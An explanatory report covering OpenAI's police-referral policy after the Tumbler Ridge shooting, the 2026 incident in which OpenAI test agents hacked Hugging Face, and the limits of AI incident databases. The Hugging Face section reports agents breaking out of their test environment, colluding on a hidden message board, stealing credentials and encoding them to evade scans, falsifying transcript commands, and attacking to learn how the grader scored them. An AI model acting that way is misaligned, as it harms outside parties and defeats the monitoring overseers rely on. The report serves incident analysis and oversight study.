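On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Within two weeks, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

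OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed the outline of events when she wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Its system for spotting banned users who return missed a second account the shooter had used. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

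Accounts of the debate inside OpenAI come from the press and from parties suing the company. Mint, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report based on people familiar with the matter, says the user described gun violence over several days. Some employees thought this might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI, alleges that reviewers concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

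Thirty lawsuits from people who were at the school also allege that executives responsible for public and political relations influenced the decision. Dnews' *OpenAI* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the claims about its internal decisions false and specifically denied that public relations had outweighed safety. Part of the dispute may stem from the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which required the danger to be both credible and imminent. Reviewers could have considered the danger credible while managers found no sign that it was imminent.

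OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, but the main change apparently came before the shooting. In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary says the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today, under the new rules. The letter does not mention any re-examination of accounts banned under the old rules. Such a re-examination might have brought this account to police attention before the shooting.

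In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated flags. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports.

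By late September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from victims, families and witnesses in the United States, as well as British Columbia's own. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the premier accusing the company of walking away from mediation. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A ruling on that request would not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

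### Two referrals that led to arrests

In Florida, a referral from OpenAI to the FBI led to a guilty plea. A 25-year-old financial analyst began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a recent break-up. His messages turned into plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend, whom he was also harassing by phone and text. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and human reviewers read them before the company informed the FBI. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*第一个被AI报警抓进去的人*, 2026), the FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest on 29 May. Detectives compared the chats with threatening texts the woman had received and judged the threat credible.

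On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea agreement he received eight years' probation and no prison term. The court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction on his record (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). His lawyer said he owned no gun (Super Express, *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI*). Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral was well founded because the stalking was already happening and the police could confirm it from the woman's phone.

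A case in Brazil is harder to judge. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

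The records in the Florida case also contained only the user's side. This can mislead investigators, because a chatbot sometimes introduces ideas itself. A user who writes "yes, and then the back door" may be describing his own plan or continuing a story that the chatbot proposed. The texts to the victim made up for the chatbot's missing replies. Without such evidence, the police need the full conversation to judge how serious the user was.

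### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to more than 200 in a quarter

OpenAI used to refer few cases to the police, typically 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's account of the *Journal* report. The account describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff discussed about ten cases to decide which to refer. Investigators wanted to report far more cases each year, but the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy.

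In one case, OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. In another, a Texas teenager spent hours at a time role-playing shooting his classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. ChatGPT continued the role-play and suggested where to enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the *Journal* knew of no violence by him since.

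In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier number. That number came from unnamed insiders rather than from OpenAI, and the two figures may count different things. If OpenAI counts police referrals as it counts child-abuse reports, one user could account for several. Still, it would take extreme repeat counting or extreme growth in users to explain a gap this large. OpenAI almost certainly refers more people than before. The cases it volunteered in those three months also outnumbered the 146 government requests for users' content that it received in the first half of the year.

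OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether the increase has made anyone safer, including the number of cases that reviewers examined. Suppose they examined 2,500 cases in a year and referred 25, or 1%. A rise to 800 referrals could mean that they greatly lowered their threshold and now refer 32% of the same 2,500 cases. It could also mean that their standard has not changed and they still refer 1%, but more sensitive software now sends them 80,000 cases.

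OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of false alarms among the additional referrals, so it is consistent with very different outcomes. Suppose 10 of the original 25 people would have attacked someone. If 200 of the 800 would have done so, the 775 extra referrals included 190 people who would have attacked someone, about one in four. If only 15 of the 800 would have, the extra referrals included five such people, or one in 155, and the other 770 people referred to the police posed no such danger.

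Outcomes would help to distinguish real threats from false alarms, although an arrest does not prove that an attack was coming. When the police visit someone and nothing happens afterwards, the visit may have prevented violence or there may never have been any danger. Comparing people just above the referral threshold with similar people just below it would also help, as far as the police can establish what became of each group. The Texas teenager and the Tumbler Ridge shooter both fell below the threshold in 2025, with very different results, but two cases cannot show how often either result occurs.

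OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. Rijo identifies these as reports of the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200 referrals. In the announcement, OpenAI does not say how many of the 200 led to arrests or charges, which countries they concerned or how many involved a threat to a particular person.

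OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. The report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and related problems. It will also contain anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, OpenAI has not committed to publishing specific figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The first edition could therefore repeat the referral count without the data needed to interpret it.

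### The duty to warn and its costs

In many US states, a therapist who learns that a patient intends to attack a particular person must take steps to protect that person. This duty to warn goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. It is an exception to patient confidentiality. Conversations with chatbots have no comparable protection, according to *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026), and Altman has called this lack of privacy a "huge issue". The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in effect asking the courts to impose a therapist's duty to warn on a company whose users never had a patient's confidentiality.

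The case for such a duty is that the company may know something that no relative, teacher or police officer knows. Banning the user without telling anyone may make matters worse, because the ban warns the user that somebody noticed, and the company can no longer see what the user does next. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the shooter used another account. British Columbia also argues in its complaint that privacy was a weak reason for silence. OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

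A company with hundreds of millions of users knows much less about each of them than a therapist knows about a patient. Attacks are rare, and novelists, frightened students and people with intrusive thoughts also write about killing, so most flags will concern harmless people. The Tumbler Ridge account became famous because its owner later carried out an attack. If OpenAI banned a thousand similar accounts that year and only one belonged to a future attacker, then under a rule broad enough to catch her, OpenAI would also have reported the other 999 users to the police.

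Police visits can themselves cause harm. OpenAI has cited the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced, and an officer who expects an armed attacker may respond with force. Users who hear of such visits may also stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, even though OpenAI's referral policy concerns danger to others. This would be a serious loss for users whom the chatbot would have persuaded to get help, but less of a loss for those whose thoughts it would have encouraged, as ChatGPT did with the Texas teenager.

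Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objects to the monitoring itself. He compares a chat with a private message, since normally only the user and the provider can see it. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child abuse. A duty to identify dangerous users would require companies to analyse private conversations. This is a strong argument against forcing a company to start scanning, but it is weaker where a company already scans for its own purposes, as OpenAI does, and the dispute is over how it should act on what it finds.

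Several of the drawbacks depend on how the company makes a referral. It could send the whole conversation, state how confident its reviewers are and ask the police to report back on what they found. A body like NCMEC could also examine reports before they reach local officers, and gain experience that no single company has. The FBI received the referral first in both the Florida and Brazilian cases, but local police still had to judge the threat in Florida.

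### Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* describes it as a response to public anger over the shooting. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error". According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to take emergency measures when a user is in crisis.

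Bill C-34 would affect police referrals mainly by making them more visible. Each company would have to publish a digital safety plan that describes any protocol it has for reporting serious risks to the police and discloses how often it uses that protocol (law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*). A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*). The bill would not oblige companies to search for harmful content, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* by the law firm Osler. Had these rules applied in 2025, they might have revealed that OpenAI referred only a few dozen people a year, but it is much less clear that they would have required OpenAI to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

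The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's vague duties and large penalties will still push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. Administrative penalties would go up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. The concern is reasonable, because a company that misses an attacker could face a fine and bad publicity, while a mistaken report mainly harms the user.

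Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, supports the bill but rejects mandatory reporting of every disturbing conversation, which he says would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He wants companies to test their safeguards and document serious failures, and he wants a regulator with the power and expertise to inspect the evidence. Such a regulator could examine cases just below the referral threshold, which a public count of referrals leaves out.

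Parliament has not yet passed the bill. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may engage. Officials have said that the bill could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator would take another 18 months, which would put the regulator in place around the end of 2028. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, it will have published four editions of its safety report by then.

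## How companies disclosed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had to account for incidents in which their own agents accessed external computer systems without permission. The best-documented case is a break-in from 11 to 13 July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents responsible, and no customer was using them. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block hacking.

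About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI measured this itself, after the incident. The case therefore gives little idea of how often customers' agents do such things, but it shows in unusual detail how two companies noticed a problem and what they made public.

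### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped to flag it. Hugging Face had told the police but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

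On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned both companies were investigating the same incident.

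OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had not traced the Hugging Face break-in without help, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean that it had.

The table separates four events that the July announcement largely treated as one. OpenAI first described three of them in detail on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

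| Event | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | Affected party told | Public told | Days from event to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents in training reach the internet | An OpenAI team, in late May | Late May, though not the leaders who handled the July alerts | OpenAI's own system | 5 August | 71 |
| 26 June: agents take administrator control of an OpenAI software server | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | 5 July | Software supplier, 6 July | 5 August | 40 |
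| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, when OpenAI identified itself as the source | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
| 19 July: agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring, on 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's own system | 5 August | 17 |

The lag depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in nine days after it began on 11 July, and 55 days after agents first got onto the internet against the company's rules.

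Other companies' incidents appear to have stayed out of public view for longer. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach was at least 91 days old. Google reportedly confirmed around 19 September an incident from a test of its Gemini model in May. The Australian government reportedly learned on 10 September that an AI agent had reached its Medicare portal without permission on 18 June, 84 days earlier. These lags include both the time a company took to discover the event and the time it then took to tell anyone, so the dates alone cannot show whether a company was slow to detect a breach or withheld what it knew.

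### Three warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report as a record of missed signals. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet against the rules and exchanging messages with other agents through a server meant for installing software. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found the same kind of message exchange, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

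The server crashed late on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. Responders investigating the crash found that agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a software flaw to the supplier. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

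OpenAI's logs had therefore produced alarms, and people had looked at them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating. The weak point was escalation, because one team knew about the messages in May and on-call staff knew in June, but the information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

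The alarms were probably easier to dismiss because they came during a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe computers. Most alerts in such a test would come from agents doing their assigned task, so staff would have good reason to expect a false alarm. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Gaps in coverage also mattered. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on employees' coding agents and much less on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is an easy test because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident. The number of false alarms also matters, because staff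 who receive many may respond as they did on 27 June.

Several security tools at Hugging Face produced signals during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT firm noze's summary of a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Nobody raised the severity of the alerts or connected them soon enough. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

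OpenAI's new rules reverse the default of 27 June. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody day or night. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. On 19 July, responders began to stop the tests more than five and a half hours after the first alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

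### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face's investigators were able to reconstruct much of the attack from records, although these had not stopped it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of the investigation. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. Many came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. The investigators matched these with the company's server records and concluded that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently related to the hacking tests.

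The agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, searching the logs for readable text found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. An alarm that scanned the same traffic for recognisable passwords during the attack would also have missed the encoded secrets.

Hugging Face used AI to read the logs and says this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The victim's emergency work would look much like an attempted attack in the commercial providers' refusal logs.

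For the outside review, Wijk and colleagues received a different set of records: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample is small, and even if the transcripts covered the agents behind all 100 messages, the result would be compatible with 3% of the activity coming from other agents, by the rule of three.

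The review changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI's first notice gave the same motive. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers. These agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Server records could show which files an agent took, but the agents' messages and reasoning made the motive clearer.

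Some of the transcripts were unreliable because agents had worked out how to make them show a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions, all of them small, obvious experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says in its technical report that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers read, but neither report clearly explains whether they are. A successful large-scale forgery might leave no trace in the transcripts. A safer log would come from a part of the system that the agent cannot influence.

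Another weakness was that the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). It missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate deception but say they might not have recognised it. They also say that people could not have read that much in the time available.

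### What each company published

A useful incident report gives a timeline, the scope of the damage, the cause and the remedy, and lets an independent party check them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

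| Element | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Brief outline on 16 July; times to the minute on 27 July | Undated outline on 21 July; table of events from 20 April to 20 July on 26 August | 7–13 July in detail |
| Scope | Review still under way on 16 July; five customer datasets in the later report | Hugging Face only on 21 July; four accounts on other services added on 28 July; full account in August | Number of agents and messages; security damage excluded |
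| Cause | Weaknesses in its data processing; attacker unknown at first | Agents fixated on the test; in August also impossible tasks, training that rewarded cheating, and missed warnings | Agents' reasoning and cooperation; training excluded |
| Remedy | Flaws closed, credentials replaced, faster alerts | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, new escalation rules | Excluded |
| Independent check | Outside forensic specialists | CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings; METR and Redwood studied behaviour | Published its own limits and terms |

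Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the intrusion ended. The notice was short and left many questions unanswered, but in it the company told users to replace their access keys, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was. When a company waits for a complete account before disclosing anything, users can't take such precautions early.

Early notices will contain mistakes, so it matters how a company corrects them. OpenAI kept its July notice online and put dated updates above the original text. It had first described the model as a "pre-release model", but wrote in an update a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a reporting failure as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each stage.

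Having two separate accounts also exposes discrepancies. According to Hugging Face's account, as relayed by noze, agents were running commands on the outside computer from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI's table lists the first such command at 08:30.

OpenAI's technical report is candid in places where the company had reasons not to be. For example, its account of the May and June warnings makes OpenAI look worse than the July notice did. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of those warnings when it published the report, and it said only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

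No independent group has checked this part of the account. METR and Redwood's review is longer than OpenAI's report, at 91 pages to 37 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers less. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the May sighting, and virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read date from 7 July or later. The review's scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

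The terms also let OpenAI remove any non-public information, and it commented on drafts. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

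A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blames OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and would consider making it compulsory after severe incidents. The criticism of the scope is fair, but the review did contradict the first public account of the agents' motive, and it improved greatly as OpenAI released more data. The reviewers' first visit lasted two days, and until their third visit they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the message board, and the reviewers substantially revised their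 report.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. In this case, an early review could have started with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the names of the people who received them. Those records are far shorter than a thousand transcripts, and an outside investigator could read them without an AI system's help.

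## Incident databases built from news and social media

The Hugging Face break-in became public because both companies published reports about it. Companies publish nothing about most AI harms, so researchers often use public databases of cases that journalists, courts or users have described.

### How the databases find and sort cases

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on people who send in sources, mainly news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors seem to send in stories they happen to read, so a small group's reading habits heavily influence the record.

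Human editors then decide whether a source describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore cannot show how often built-in safeguards work.

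In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828. The number of incidents may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, and a later edition by Atherton reports 148 between May and July. This 37% rise partly reflects how quickly editors work and how far back they look. For example, one entry from November 2026 concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that began in 2022.

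The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger database sorted by language models. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models also label each article separately, and the system uses the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm. Finally, the system finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

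The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November 2026, but this total is a poor measure of harm. Many entries involve no harm yet. Of 17 entries at the top of the list, ten were hazards, including a papal warning about military AI and a JP Morgan forecast of job losses. The monitor also separates incidents from hazards inconsistently. It labelled possible layoffs at the software company SAP as an incident, although its own summary says that SAP was only considering them. A single entry can also cover many events, and one covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea.

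The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from the public. It includes events that could cause harm as well as those that have, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses two classification schemes. One records whether a human or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The other sorts incidents into seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions. The AI Incident Database uses MIT's categories and others, but Sidhu and colleagues found that no scheme covers all of its entries, so a count by category may leave out unclassified incidents.

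### One case in two databases

The two main databases recorded the Tumbler Ridge shooting very differently. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) repeated the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's messages and banned her account. It added that she had apparently made a Roblox game simulating a mass shooting, and that local police already knew of her instability.

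The story is one of 44 reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. Others cover the later lawsuits and OpenAI's apology, which the database's editors treat as developments in the same incident. The count measures press coverage, not independent sources, since several reports repeat the *Journal*'s findings.

An editor condensed this material into a short record. Its title refers to OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police, and its date is that of the shooting, not the decision eight months earlier. The record names OpenAI as developer and deployer and lists students and teachers among those harmed. According to a note, the editor included the case because of how OpenAI flagged and escalated the messages. The summary leaves out the game and the earlier police contact, which both matter for judging what a referral would have added.

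Software then assigned the MIT categories, placing the incident under "governance failure", within socioeconomic and environmental harms, with a human as the main cause. This is defensible if the incident is OpenAI's decision, but a researcher who searched only the malicious-use category would miss one of the best-known cases of a chatbot user who went on to kill.

The OECD monitor has at least three entries for the same shooting. OECD's *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), from 21 February, lists the system's task as detecting events or anomalies. That describes OpenAI's monitoring software, although the entry's explanation also relies on the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OECD's *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI Safety* (2026) followed four days later, and lawsuits against OpenAI prompted OECD's *OpenAI Sued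 Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) in September.

The three summaries give death tolls of eight, nine and eight because only the second includes the shooter. Adding them would give 25 deaths for an attack that killed eight people and the shooter. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor can also merge separate incidents into one event. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) combines an overdose in California, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida.

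### How cleaning the data changes a trend

Duplicates and combined entries can make a trend look much steeper than it is. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. Their results depend heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | about tenfold |
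| OECD monitor: individual cases | 1 | 3 | threefold |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | sixfold |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | threefold |
| AI Incident Database: harms, as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |

Most of the 77 OECD matches were repeated coverage of the same cases and lawsuits, or general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. Three individual cases remained, with four harms in total. The 12 matches in the AI Incident Database were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite entries. Two of the composite entries accounted for nearly all of the estimated harms. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm.

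After cleaning, both databases show a threefold increase, but this agreement is weak evidence of a real rise. The databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, and the counts are tiny. If the true rate had been the same in both years, there would still be a 31% chance that at least three of the four OECD cases came in the second year.

Most harms never reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that lead to inclusion. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, keep a record and report it, and then a database must pick up the report and judge that it fits its criteria. If half of the remaining harms passed each step, about 1.6% would enter the database.

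The steps also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking chatbot answer in the United States is likely to be included because it is easy to recognise and spreads quickly online. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The people it rejects may never learn why, and no single case would be newsworthy.

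Classification also adds errors. In a small check of the chatbot search, pairs of human raters had an average agreement of 0.68 on whether an incident matched, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with the humans was 0.81, so it was not obviously worse. But its agreement with one rater was 1, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this rater may have seen the model's labels.

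### Adjusting for exposure

Even a perfect count of harmful conversations would partly reflect growing use, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each has grown. They start with a precise question that specifies the people at risk, the exposure, the harm and the period. For self-harm, they need the number of conversations in which US users seek support and the number in which the chatbot responds badly.

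Since no source reports either number, they build both from other figures:

1. **Users.** They take ChatGPT's weekly users, estimate the US share at 18%, and scale up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** They apply OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot. The annual totals are about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
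3. **Harm.** Based on OpenAI's tests, they assume that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, while exposure tripled. Harm per exposure therefore fell to

(4 / 12) / (2.4 / 4) ≈ 0.56

of its earlier level. (The paper prints this step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which has the division upside down.) Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each exposure is becoming less dangerous.

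The harm figure is exposure multiplied by the share of bad replies, so the number of users largely cancels out, leaving a comparison between the 60% share assumed for 2024 and an average of 33% for 2025. Both percentages rest on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which used deliberately difficult conversations. The share of bad replies in ordinary use was therefore probably lower, and 4 million may be much too high. The decline could still be real if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years.

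The result also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. Suppose instead that ChatGPT had 65% of these conversations in 2025 and the others stayed at 60% bad replies. The overall share would then be

0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 43%.

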